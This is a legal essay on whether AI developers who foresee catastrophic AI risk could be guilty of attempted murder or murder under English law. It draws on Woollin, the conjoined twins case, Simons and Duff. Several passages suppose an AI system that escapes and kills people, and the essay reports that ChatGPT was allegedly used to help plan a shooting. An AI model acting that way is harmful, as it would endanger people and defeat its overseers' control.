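Nobody has yet died in the kind of catastrophe these developers predict, so nobody can have committed murder by causing one. But English law also punishes attempted murder. According to the Law Commission, the defendant must intend to kill and must do something "more than merely preparatory" towards killing. An intention to cause really serious harm is enough for murder but not for attempted murder, so a developer who foresaw only mass injury could not be guilty of the attempt, however certain he was that the injuries would occur.

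Oblique intention can satisfy the first requirement. In Walker and Hayles, reported in 1990, two men threw another from a third-floor balcony, and he survived. The trial judge told the jury they could infer an intention to kill if the men had known there was a "very high degree of probability" of death. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions. It preferred the phrase "virtual certainty" but did not consider the judge's wording a misdirection.

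That was eight years before Woollin, and a judge today would be unwise to copy the wording. If a court accepted it, a developer who thinks catastrophe is 95% likely would be more likely to be convicted of attempted murder than of murder. That would be absurd, because attempted murder is supposed to require the narrower intention.

The objective limb requires that death was virtually certain in fact, and attempts also show how awkward this requirement is. The victim of an attempted murder has survived, so jurors would have to decide that his death had been virtually certain but that something unforeseen saved him. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 lets a court judge a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, so someone who shoots at an empty bed can be guilty of attempting to murder the person he thought was in it. If a developer released a system convinced that it would kill everyone,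 it would be odd to acquit him merely because, unknown to him, the system was harmless.

The second requirement, according to the Law Commission, is that the defendant has moved beyond planning and preparation into execution, though he need not have done the last act in his power. In a 1990 case, a man named Jones bought guns, shortened the barrel of one and waited for his former lover's new partner. The Court of Appeal thought that these steps might be only preparation, but that Jones had gone far enough when he got into the victim's car and pointed the loaded gun at him. In 1996 the court quashed the conviction for attempted false imprisonment of a man named Geddes, who had been in a school lavatory with a knife, rope and tape but had not yet approached a pupil.

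By that standard, most AI research is at most preparation. A developer who hires staff, buys chips, publishes papers or trains a smaller model is a long way from an act that could kill everyone, even if he is certain his work will lead to one. The final training run is harder to classify. If he expects to test the model and then decide what to do with it, he is still preparing. If he expects it to escape and kill people without any further human decision, starting the run is more like lighting a fuse. Releasing a system that he expects to be fatal would go beyond preparation on almost any view.

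The Law Commission proposed changes to attempted murder in June 2026, as part of its plan to divide murder into two degrees. Under the proposals in its consultation questions, the offence would cover only attempted first-degree murder, for which the defendant must intend to kill. Someone who tried to cause serious injury without killing would be guilty of an existing offence, such as attempting to cause grievous bodily harm.

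These proposals would make the law more coherent, because the attempt and the completed crime would require the same intention. They would hardly affect AI developers, since attempted murder already requires an intention to kill. If the police stopped a developer minutes before he released a system that he thought had a 25% chance of killing everyone, he would have gone far beyond preparation but would still lack an intention to kill.

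## Adding up many risks and many victims

If enough people face a low risk, it can become nearly certain that someone will be harmed. Suppose the director of an engineering firm thinks that each bridge he builds has a 2% chance of killing a worker. He can expect any one bridge to go up without a death. But if the risks are independent, the chance that 230 bridges all go up without a death is 0.98 to the power of 230, or about 1%. If he plans to build 230, he is about 99% sure that his work will kill someone.

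A carmaker can be even more certain that someone will die. If each of a million cars has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone through a mechanical fault, the carmaker should expect about ten deaths, and the chance of no deaths is about one in 22,000.

Hardly anyone would call either person a murderer, but the Woollin direction, read literally, might cover both. Both know that someone's death is virtually certain, and the direction does not require them to know who will die.

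### Simons on statistical knowledge

The American law professor Kenneth Simons examined this puzzle in "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012). He wrote mainly about American law, in which knowledge is often a separate fault element. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal codes, defines knowledge of a result as awareness that it is "practically certain", which is close to the foresight that English law requires.

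Simons distinguishes individualised from statistical knowledge. A person has individualised knowledge if he knows that his act will harm a particular victim, and statistical knowledge if he knows only that an activity, or a long series of acts, will very probably harm someone. Courts and ordinary people usually treat individualised knowledge as much more blameworthy. Simons thinks they are broadly right, though he finds the difference hard to justify.

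Simons bases his defence on how concentrated the risk is. Knowingly exposing a person to a highly concentrated risk of serious harm is especially hard to justify. A man who drives at a pedestrian he can see does this, but the director of the engineering firm does not, because each of his workers faces only a small risk. The director is nearly certain that someone will die because his firm builds so many bridges, and Simons doubts that scale makes someone more culpable if each risk was justified on its own. Otherwise a big, careful firm could be guilty of knowing killing when a small, careless one was not. A builder who runs a 10% risk of a death at each of three sites has only a 27% chance of killing anyone, although he treats his workers far worse than the director does.

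The defence is limited. Someone who takes a thousand unjustified risks may still be reckless in taking each one. Not knowing who the victim will be is also no defence for a killer. A man who puts one poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, but he knows that whoever drinks it will die. American civil law has a similar limit. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an authoritative summary of the law on civil wrongs, advises courts to treat near-certain knowledge of harm as intention only where the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group within a localised area.

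These limits don't settle every case. Suppose a manufacturer learns that one bottle in a batch of a million contains poison, can't tell which, and ships them all. Each customer's risk is one in a million, ten times lower than the risk from each car in the earlier example. Yet he seems to have knowingly killed whoever drank the poison. The lethal bottle already existed when he made a single decision to ship the batch, and he could have saved the victim by holding the batch back. The size of the market therefore can't by itself excuse someone who knowingly releases a lethal defect.

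American prosecutors have been cautious even when they thought a manufacturer knew about a specific flaw. Just Security describes an Indiana case against Ford after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a crash that killed three people. The prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew of the flaw and ignored it to save money, but they charged the company only with reckless homicide, and the jury acquitted Ford.

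### A billion users

A developer whose chatbot has a billion users is in much the same position as the carmaker. If the chatbot causes one death a year for every 200 million users, he should expect five deaths a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%.

But the developer must be sure that the chatbot will cause deaths, not just that some users will die after talking to it. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide, so roughly 90,000 of a billion users would die this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The chatbot might prevent some of these deaths and cause others, so the developer can be certain that some users will die and still be quite unsure whether he will have killed any of them.

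A developer may be sure that his product will kill a few people and still think extinction has only a 10% chance. His certainty about the few deaths doesn't raise the chance of extinction. A person can intend one result of an act without intending another. If the van driver knows that he will crush the bicycle and sees a slight chance that the collision will start a fire, he may have intended to damage the bicycle but not to burn down the street.

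A critic might reply that murder requires only an intention to kill someone. Under the rule of transferred malice, a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murdering the second. So if a developer released a model knowing that it would kill a few users, and it killed everyone, he might be guilty of murdering everyone. The argument has some force if the first deaths count as intended, which Simons's analysis gives reason to doubt. Even then, the rule only determines which deaths he must answer for, so he still wouldn't have intended a catastrophe he thought unlikely.

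Adding up victims also works differently when they would all die together. Suppose each of eight billion people has a 10% chance of dying because of an AI system. If their fates were independent, about 800 million deaths would be virtually certain. If the danger is extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does, and there is a 90% chance that nobody does. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, but the developer could be virtually certain of killing someone only in the first.

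This may seem perverse, because many people would think the risk of extinction worse. It follows from a test that depends on how likely a result is, not how bad it would be. A 10% risk of death is enormous by the standards of bridges and cars, so a developer could not defend it with Simons's argument about small, dispersed risks. He would instead argue that he did not expect anyone to die.

### The Florida investigation

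Florida is criminally investigating OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which the gunman allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan. The state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of the company to cover possible criminal charges and then filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026, according to WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

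*Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier said he would also push for new laws. A prosecutor confident that existing law covered OpenAI would have less need for new offences, though he might only want heavier penalties.

Later that month Uthmeier asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) described this as an escalation of his legal fight with the company. The request is part of the civil suit, which *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026) linked to the alleged use of ChatGPT in a mass shooting. As of the end of September 2026, no criminal charge was known.

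To convict someone at OpenAI of helping the gunman commit murder, prosecutors would have to prove a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done", as Florida's standard jury instruction on helping with a crime requires. Proof that a developer expected some user to plan a killing would not be enough, and the same is true in English law.

Just Security compares two American prosecutions that show what evidence of such an intention might look like. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's rules. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

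Like FedEx, a chatbot company offers one product to everybody, and most customers use it lawfully. But a chatbot can also give a would-be killer advice tailored to his plan, which is closer to what Backpage's staff did for their customers. Unlike Backpage's staff, though, the chatbot company's employees may not have written the advice or even seen it. If an employee had read the gunman's conversations and understood what he was planning, that employee would have had individualised knowledge. Prosecutors would still have to show that the employee meant to help.

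Prosecutors might do better with a charge that doesn't require such an intention. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", roughly a reckless disregard for human life. They could then use what OpenAI's staff knew about dangerous conversations in general as evidence, but the Pinto verdict suggests that a jury may want proof of more than knowledge of a danger.

### Taking the same gamble again and again

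Building several dangerous systems can raise the chance of extinction itself. Suppose a developer builds a series of systems, each with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving n systems is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe at some point is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This passes 95% at 29 systems and 99% at 44.

The table gives the number of rounds needed at several levels of risk.

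| Risk in each round | Passes 50% | Passes 95% | Passes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 rounds | 299 rounds | 459 rounds |
| 5% | 14 rounds | 59 rounds | 90 rounds |
| 10% | 7 rounds | 29 rounds | 44 rounds |
| 25% | 3 rounds | 11 rounds | 17 rounds |

Putting a published p(doom) into the left-hand column would be a mistake, because it already combines the risks of many training runs. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers ten years, during which companies will train many models. Someone who expects 20 dangerous training runs in a decade and puts the total risk at 10% thinks each run carries a risk of about 0.5%, if he treats them as independent. Using 10% as the risk of each run would count the same danger twenty times.

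The calculation matters for a developer who really sees a 10% risk in each round and means to continue indefinitely. Before every round, he could correctly say that the round is unlikely to cause catastrophe. He might then bring about a disaster that was almost certain from the start, without ever taking a step he thought would probably be fatal.

### Whether a policy can be one act

Suppose a man has a ten-chamber revolver that holds one bullet. He plans to fire once at each of 44 strangers, spinning the cylinder before every shot, so he is 99% sure at the outset that he will kill someone. If he instead fixed 44 such revolvers to a frame and fired them all with one button, a jury could treat pressing it as a single act that was virtually certain to kill. It would be strange if he could avoid a murder conviction by firing the shots one at a time.

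English law sometimes treats several acts as one. In *Thabo Meli*, a 1954 Privy Council appeal from southern Africa, a group of men struck a victim on the head as part of a plan to kill him, then rolled him over a low cliff to make the death look like an accident. He was still alive, and died of exposure. The men argued that they had no intention to kill when they left him there, because they thought he was already dead. The court refused to divide up what it saw as one series of acts. But the men had intended to kill from the start, so the decision doesn't establish that a court can create an intention by adding together risks that each fell far short of it.

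A developer's policy would most resemble the frame of revolvers if he made it hard to reverse, for example by automating the training and release of 44 systems or ordering his staff to continue regardless of test results. If he believed that each system carried an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, he would know when he committed himself that catastrophe was about 99% likely. A court could reasonably treat that commitment as the relevant act, although 99% is a borderline case of virtual certainty.

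Most plans allow the developer to stop. If he intends to review the evidence after each system, he has not yet decided to build the 44th, and on these figures there is only about a 1% chance that anyone will survive long enough to build it. But he can't honestly count on stopping if he has ignored every warning so far. Jurors could use that record to judge whether his reviews were genuine or he had already decided to continue whatever they showed.

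Few individuals would be responsible for all 44 rounds anyway. A chief executive who approves three systems before leaving takes a combined risk of about 27%. His successors make their own decisions, so it would be unfair to attribute the company's later risks to him unless he had committed the company to taking them.

### Whether the risks are independent

Unlike a roll of a die, the outcome of building one AI system can be strong evidence about the next. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that his alignment method is sound, in which case every system he builds is safe. If the method is flawed, each system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. The first system then carries a 10% risk, as before. But however many systems he builds, the total risk cannot exceed 50%, which is the chance that the method is flawed.

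Survival would also give him reason to be more confident. After ten systems without a catastrophe, the chance that the method is flawed would have fallen from 50% to about 10%, and the risk from the next system would be about 2%. If a flawed method were certain to kill everyone the first time, surviving the first system would show that there was no danger.

Developers might also improve their methods over time. If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each new system, the total risk stays below 19% no matter how many they build.

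But success with weak systems may be poor evidence about powerful ones, as Irving warned. If the risk starts at 1% and doubles with each system, it reaches 64% at the seventh, and the combined risk over all seven is about 82%. A constant 10% risk per system would give a combined risk of only 52%. A developer who believed the danger was growing this quickly would soon reach a system he thought almost certain to kill everyone. If he built it anyway, a jury could consider that decision without adding up the earlier risks.

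## Whether foresight is intention or only evidence of it

Suppose a developer builds a system that kills people, and the jurors are sure that the deaths were virtually certain and that he knew this when he built it. He tells them he never wanted anyone to die and had good reasons for going ahead. Lawyers have disagreed since 1998 about whether the jurors must then find that he intended the deaths.

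On one reading of Woollin, the definition reading, jurors who find that the defendant knew his actions were virtually certain to cause deaths must find that he intended those deaths, because knowing that a result is virtually certain is a way of intending it. On the evidence reading, his knowledge is only evidence of intention, though usually very strong evidence, so the jurors may accept everything the prosecution has proved about his foresight and still decline to find that he intended the deaths.

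### The wording of Woollin

The view that foresight is intention rests mainly on one sentence from Lord Steyn, who told the House of Lords that the effect of Lord Lane's direction was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He also said that the direction stated what state of mind "is sufficient for murder" when the defendant has no purpose to kill or seriously injure. If foresight is sufficient, jurors who find that the defendant had it have nothing more to decide about intention.

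Lord Lane followed his direction with a comment that when a man realises that death or serious harm is practically inevitable, "the inference may be irresistible" that he intended it. The words "inference" and "may" suit the reading that foresight is only evidence of intention, but Lord Steyn said that the comment was not part of the model direction.

The direction itself, which is what jurors hear, suggests instead that foresight is only evidence of intention. It forbids jurors to find intention unless the foresight is proved, but it doesn't require them to find intention once the foresight is proved. Lord Steyn could have added that requirement, but he changed only one word of Lord Lane's text. The Judicial College's written questions also leave intention as a separate last step.

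### The conjoined twins

Two years after *Woollin*, in *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), three Court of Appeal judges had to apply it to surgeons they admired. The twins, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary, were joined at the pelvis. Mary's heart and lungs were useless, and she lived because Jodie's heart pumped blood for both of them. The strain would probably kill both within months. If the surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life, but Mary would die when they clamped the shared artery. The parents refused consent on religious grounds, and the hospital asked the court to allow the operation.

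Lord Justice Ward treated foresight of a virtually certain death as intention itself. He reasoned that the surgeons knew Mary's death was virtually certain, so in law they would intend to kill her, however unpalatable it was to say that they had "murderous intent". Lord Justice Brooke thought that an English court "would inevitably find" the same. He may have been predicting a verdict, which would be consistent with foresight being either intention or only evidence of it.

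Lord Justice Robert Walker disagreed. Stephen Woollin had thrown his son in a temper, and the judge thought the speeches in Woollin's case "say nothing at all" about someone who acts for a good purpose that cannot be achieved without bad consequences. He concluded that Mary's death would be neither the purpose nor the intention of the surgery.

All three judges allowed the operation. The surgeons separated the twins that November. Mary died and Jodie survived. Because Ward and Brooke thought the surgeons would intend to kill Mary, they needed another reason why the killing would not be murder.

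Brooke also used a narrower meaning of intention in the same judgment. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids depriving anyone of life "intentionally", and he and Robert Walker took this to cover only killing on purpose. On Brooke's view, the surgeons would therefore kill Mary intentionally under the English law of murder but not under the Convention. This result is odd if intention is simply a fact about the surgeons' minds, but makes more sense if the law of murder extends the word's meaning, as supporters of the definition reading understand Woollin to do.

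### A drowning and a stabbing

The clearest support for treating foresight as only evidence of intention comes from a 2003 murder appeal, which Yule describes in *R v Matthews and Alleyne (2003)*. A group of young men robbed Jonathan Coles and threw him off a bridge into a river, although he had told them he couldn't swim, and he drowned. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that the defendants intended to kill Coles if they knew his death was virtually certain and did not mean to save him. Two of the men appealed, arguing that the judge had turned a rule of evidence into a rule of law.

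The Court of Appeal agreed with them that Woollin had not made foresight of a virtual certainty the same thing as intention, and that the judge should have used the word "unless", as the direction does. But it upheld the convictions. Lord Justice Rix thought there was "very little to choose" between the two kinds of rule once the prosecution had to prove foresight of a virtual certainty. He could not see how the jurors could have failed to find intention if they were sure that these men knew Coles would drown and meant not to save him.

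That is surely right about men who rob a stranger and throw him in a river, because their reasons would give a jury no cause to hesitate. The difference between the readings matters only for defendants more like the surgeons.

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) supports the view that foresight is only evidence of intention in broader language, although its facts are less relevant. One evening in June 2011, Ameen Jogee and his friend Hirsi drank, took drugs and became more aggressive. After two in the morning they went back to the house of a woman in Leicester who had told them to stay away. Hirsi took a knife from her kitchen and stabbed her partner to death while Jogee, holding a bottle, shouted encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm.

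The judge had correctly applied a rule from the 1980s, but the Supreme Court held that the rule was a mistake. It was wrong to "equate foresight with intent to assist", because foresight is only evidence of that intent. The court said that since 1967 intention "may be, but need not necessarily be, inferred" from the foreseeability of consequences. It cited a remark that Lord Steyn himself had made in another case the year before Woollin to show that foresight and intention are not synonymous.

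However, Jogee had foreseen only that something might happen. Neither side of the argument about Woollin thinks that foreseeing a possibility amounts to intention, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether foreseeing a virtual certainty does. A supporter of the definition reading can accept the result and treat the court's wider remarks as loosely worded.

Later appeals have tended to concern whether the judge needed to give an extended direction on intent. LCCSA's *R v Hamid Suhad (2012)* (2012) reports one in which the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction for wounding with intent although the judge had not expanded on the meaning of intent. No appellate court is known to have settled the disagreement over Woollin. The view that foresight is only evidence of intention is the safer statement of the present law, since the Court of Appeal adopted it in a murder case and the wording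 of Jogee supports it. A developer who knew his system would kill people could therefore still ask the jury not to find that he intended their deaths.

### What the jurors would be deciding

It is hard to say what that request would mean, because the jurors already accept that he knew he would kill someone but was not trying to. There seems to be no further fact about his mind for them to discover.

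Jeremy Horder, a criminal law professor, thinks juries would be making a moral judgment and should be free to make it. In 1995 he argued for leaving them some "moral elbow-room", because no definition can anticipate every case in which it would be wrong to call someone a murderer. He was later the Law Commission's criminal law commissioner, and held that post in 2006 when it recommended that juries keep this freedom.

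Robert Walker mentioned a mountaineering accident that shows the attraction of Horder's view. Simon Yates was holding Joe Simpson on a rope over a precipice in the Andes. After an hour he was exhausted and could not pull Simpson up, so he cut the rope. Simpson landed on a bridge of snow, survived, and later told Yates, "You did right." If Simpson had died and Yates had been virtually certain that he would, cutting the rope would be an intentional killing under the definition reading, and many jurors would want the option of finding otherwise.

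Alan Norrie, another legal academic, agrees that the jurors would be making a moral judgment but thinks the law has failed to acknowledge this. Criminal lawyers say motive is irrelevant to guilt and intention depends only on what the defendant wanted or knew. Norrie argues that people don't regard someone as an intentional killer unless he has also crossed a "moral threshold", and that the word "find" lets jurors consider this without anyone telling them to.

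Critics such as A. P. Simester object to leaving juries so much discretion on this point. Two people who did the same thing with the same knowledge might receive different verdicts because their juries felt differently about them, and neither judge would have told the jury which reasons should count.

The objection is especially serious for AI developers, because people disagree strongly about the value of their work. A juror who expects AI to cure her son's illness may acquit a developer whom another juror, who has lost his job to AI, would convict. The other parts of the direction make jurors put aside their opinion of the project and consider what the developer knew, but on the evidence reading that opinion can still affect the last step, when they decide whether to find intention.

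### Steane, Adams and Gillick

English judges have sometimes found no guilty intention because the defendant had a good motive, and a developer's lawyer would start with three of these cases.

Anthony Steane was a British actor working in Germany when the Second World War began. The Germans beat him and threatened to put his wife and children in a concentration camp, and he agreed to broadcast for Germany. After the war an English jury convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy, with intent to assist the enemy. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction in 1947. It held that the jury could not convict him if he might have acted only to save his family, although he could hardly have doubted that his broadcasts would be of some use to Germany.

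In 1957 prosecutors accused an Eastbourne doctor, John Bodkin Adams, of murdering an elderly patient with heroin and morphine. The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that a doctor may do "all that is proper and necessary" to relieve pain, even if this incidentally shortens the patient's life. The jury acquitted Adams in less than an hour.

In the third case, Victoria Gillick challenged official guidance, arguing that a doctor who gave contraceptives to a girl under 16 would be helping a man to have unlawful sex with her. The House of Lords rejected her argument in 1985. Lord Scarman said that a doctor's honest clinical judgment was "a complete negation of the guilty mind" needed for that crime. Robert Walker relied on this in the twins' case and thought the same principle could apply to murder in such exceptional circumstances.

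None of the cases would help a developer much. Steane's offence required an intention to assist the enemy, which is easier to read as a purpose than the intention required for murder. He had also acted under threats, and a court today would probably consider a defence of duress.

The rule in Adams may be about causation rather than intention. In a 1993 case about withdrawing treatment, Lord Goff said that when a doctor's treatment is lawful, the law regards the disease as the only cause of death. A developer whose system killed healthy people could not attribute their deaths to disease.

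The doctors in Adams and Gillick were also treating the person who might suffer the harm. Ward and Brooke refused to extend the rule about painkillers to the twins because the operation would kill Mary without benefiting her. Most of the people an AI system might kill are not in the developer's care and have never asked him for anything.

A doctor loses this protection if the treatment has no use except to kill. In 1992 a jury convicted Nigel Cox of attempted murder for injecting a dying patient with potassium chloride. He wanted to end her suffering, but the drug is not a painkiller and could end it only by stopping her heart. The judge had told the jury to consider Cox's "primary purpose".

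### Admitting the intention and arguing necessity

Ward and Brooke took a more direct approach, accepting that the surgeons would intend to kill Mary and then asking whether the law could permit it. One advantage is that judges have to state which reasons count, so the next defendant knows what the law allows.

Brooke relied on the defence of necessity and took its three requirements from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen. The act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, the defendant must do no more than is reasonably necessary, and the evil he inflicts must not be out of proportion to the evil he avoids. Ward compared the operation to defending Jodie against a fatal threat. He also stressed that the surgeons owed legal duties to both girls and could not perform one without breaching the other.

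A developer who is virtually certain that his system will kill everyone satisfies the foresight test. The same belief leaves him with almost no defence if he argues that he has to build his system first because a reckless rival is about to build one that will kill everyone. He is inflicting the same evil that he claims to be avoiding.

A developer would have a better argument if he expected to kill some people and save the rest. Robert Walker described the commander of an Australian warship with a serious fire in its engine room. To save the ship and the rest of the crew, the commander had the room sealed and flooded with gas, knowing that this would kill anyone still alive inside. Suppose the developer is certain that his system will kill thousands of people while it disables a rival's system, and equally certain that the rival's system would otherwise kill everyone. He satisfies the requirement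 of proportion at least as well as the commander did.

The developer would still have to show that killing them was necessary. The commander had minutes to act and no one to ask, whereas a developer may have months to warn governments or publish what he knows about the rival. The surgeons' legal duty to Jodie also has no obvious equivalent, because English law does not normally require people to rescue strangers.

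The courts have been very reluctant to allow necessity as a defence to murder. In 1884 two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy were found guilty of murder, although they might otherwise have starved. Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" In the twins' case, Brooke's answer was that a court could be, because surgeons who plan such an operation can nearly always ask one first. No developer is known to have asked a court for permission to put everyone at risk, and no procedure seems to exist for doing so.

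Ward limited the twins' decision to cases where one person can't survive independently and, by staying alive, will soon kill another. University Hospital Southampton's *Separating conjoined twins* reports considerable doubt about whether surgeons could rely on the decision today, even for a similar operation. The law may change, since the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) says there will be a separate consultation on complete defences to homicide, and Rozenberg expects that consultation in the summer of 2027.

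### The reasons developers give

Developers who warn of catastrophe tend to give two reasons for continuing. The first is the good that AI could do. Dario Amodei suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, and Demis Hassabis has spoken of using AI to cure all disease.

The other reason is that someone will build it anyway. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 describing how its Claude models should think and behave. In it, the company acknowledges that it may be developing one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

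Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written at length about the risk of AI seeking power, explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic. He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he believed he could do good there by helping to shape Claude's character.

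If these reasons are sincere, they show that the person does not think catastrophe is virtually certain. Someone who was sure that his system would soon kill everyone could not be building it to cure cancer, because he would expect no patients to survive. Nor could he be making a calculated bet if he were sure he would lose. Carlsmith's estimate, though alarming, is far from certainty. The dispute about Woollin would therefore not arise for these developers, because their motives would already be evidence that they did not foresee catastrophe as virtually certain.

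A developer who was certain of disaster would need a different reason to continue. He might want to be rich or famous for the time that remained, or be too curious to stop. The evidence reading would help him little, since a jury that accepted either explanation would readily find intention. His most sympathetic reason would be that he was trying to prevent something even worse.

### Wilson's exception

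William Wilson, a criminal law scholar, proposed a limited exception for defendants who acted to avoid the very outcome they foresaw. The Law Commission's 2005 proviso about a result that it was someone's "specific purpose to avoid" has much the same effect. Either rule would give jurors a reason they could apply, whereas treating foresight only as evidence of intention leaves them to find their own.

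The exception is most useful when a rescue is nearly hopeless. Suppose the father in the burning attic thinks his daughter has a one in a thousand chance of surviving the fall and no chance in the fire. He is virtually certain that throwing her from the window will kill her, so under the definition reading he kills her intentionally if she dies. The exception avoids this result because he throws her to keep her alive.

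A developer may believe that his own system has a one in a thousand chance of being safe and that a rival's has none. If he builds his system for the sake of that chance, he is in a similar position, because he too is acting to keep people alive.

On its wording, the exception covers a developer who builds in order to prevent a worse-built system, if that is really why he builds. A critic might object that the deaths he is trying to prevent would be caused by the rival's system, while the deaths he foresees would be caused by his own. But the father is also trying to prevent one kind of death, by fire, while foreseeing another, by falling. If both count as the death of his daughter under the exception, both of the developer's outcomes must count as the death of everyone.

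That conclusion should make people uneasy about Wilson's exception. The father can see the fire, but the developer relies on a prediction about what other people will do, and his own work may make it come true by forcing them to hurry. If he is wrong about the rival, he may kill eight billion people who were never in danger. A necessity defence would require him to show that he had no less harmful way to avoid the disaster. The exception depends only on what he was trying to do, so it would protect a developer who had talked himself into a foolish belief about his rivals as fully as one who was right.

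This may be correct as an account of intention, since a foolish rescuer is still trying to rescue someone. It also shows that a verdict of "no intention" would leave largely open whether he should have acted.

The exception works less well for the developer who expects to kill thousands in order to save everyone else. He is trying to avoid extinction, but he accepts that success will involve those deaths and does nothing to avoid them. The people he kills are in much the same position as Mary, who would have died soon anyway and gained nothing from the operation. He should have to argue necessity, as her surgeons did.

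### Profit and ambition

A developer who wants to keep a careless rival from winning may also stand to become extremely rich, but the money doesn't prove that the first reason is false. A surgeon who would not operate without her fee is still trying to save the patient. The jury acquitted Adams of murder even though he kept his patient's Rolls-Royce and a chest of her silver after she died.

A more revealing test is what the developer would do if every other company stopped and he could verify that they had. If he still went ahead with a system that he was virtually certain would kill people, he was never building it to prevent a rival from building a worse one, and the exception would not protect him. If he stopped too, his hope of making a fortune would not matter.

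The July 2026 appeal for tools to pace AI development is some evidence that its signatories would slow down if others did. But a developer can support a general slowdown that he expects never to happen, so jurors would learn more from how he behaved when stopping was a real possibility.

Ambition can be harder to separate from the wish to protect people, because a person may sincerely believe that the world is safest if he wins. One test is how he would feel if an equally careful competitor finished first. If he only wanted to prevent a badly built system, he would be relieved and might offer to help. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first. A developer who argued for keeping such a promise even if he would lose the lead would give jurors strong evidence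 of his purpose. If he instead found a reason to distrust every competitor who got ahead of him, they could fairly conclude that he was building the system in order to win.

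## Aiming at a result and foreseeing it

A murderer who wants his victim dead and a developer who knows that his system will kill people can be equally sure of the result, and English law allows a jury to find that both intended it. Long before Woollin, philosophers were arguing about whether the two really have something in common or whether lawyers have stretched the word "intend" to cover someone who deserves the same verdict.

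The term "oblique" comes from Jeremy Bentham, who in 1789 divided intended consequences into two kinds. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff quotes Bentham's definitions in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). A consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was part of the chain of causes that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person had it in mind and it "appeared likely", but the prospect was not part of that chain. A developer's chain might include the prospects of curing disease, becoming rich and beating a rival. The prospect of everyone dying is not part of the chain, and he would act more readily if he did not foresee it.

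Bentham counted foreseeing a result without aiming at it as a kind of intention because, according to Duff, he saw no crucial moral difference between the two. "Likely" is a much looser standard than virtual certainty.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took a similar view. In *Methods of Ethics* he thought it best, for exact moral or legal discussion, to count as intended "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable". He reasoned that people cannot escape responsibility for foreseen harm by pleading that they did not want it. He admitted that in ordinary speech "intention" usually refers to consequences the person desires, so he was knowingly recommending a broader use of the word.

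Sidgwick's reason doesn't require so wide a definition of intention. A driver who overtakes in a narrow lane and kills a cyclist is responsible for the death even if he didn't intend it. If "probable" means more likely than not, even Sidgwick's definition would leave out most of the developers who have published estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

### Whether the plan would have failed

Duff thinks that Sidgwick's followers and their opponents are each half right, because "intended" and "intentional" mean different things. In the chapter *Intention in Action*, he offers a "test of failure" for whether an effect was intended. Someone intended an effect he expected if he would regard his action as a failure without it. Otherwise it was only a side effect.

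Duff imagines a lecturer who fails a student's essay because it deserves to fail. He knows the grade will hurt her, and he likes the idea because she has annoyed him all term. But he does not intend to hurt her. If she shrugs it off, he has still done what he set out to do, which was to give the essay a fair grade.

The test covers means as well as ends if one applies it based on what the person believed when he acted. A fraudster who sends a begging letter thinks he must deceive the reader to get her money. He therefore intends to deceive her, even if she sees through the letter and sends the money out of kindness.

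Duff therefore disagrees with Lord Bridge about the fugitive on the Manchester plane. If the man simply took the first available plane, he did not intend to go to Manchester, because he would have escaped just as well if it had landed at Luton.

Suppose a developer is convinced that his system will kill everyone, but when he switches it on, it cures several diseases and harms nobody. His plan has not failed, so he did not intend the deaths. The answer is the same whether he had put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or 99.9%, because the test does not depend on probability once the person thinks the result is possible.

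Duff thinks Mrs Hyam did not intend to kill anyone but did intend to put people in danger, because a harmless fire would not have frightened Mrs Booth. A developer, by contrast, doesn't need his system to be dangerous, since he would have lost nothing if it turned out to have been safe all along.

Duff does not think this should save a developer who was certain of catastrophe from a murder conviction. He would say that this developer killed people *intentionally*. On Duff's account, a person brings about a side effect intentionally if he is sure it will follow and it gives him a reason not to act. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows he will leave footprints, but normally they are no reason to stay off it, so it would be odd to say he marked the snow intentionally. It would not be odd if the owner had asked everyone to leave the snow untouched.

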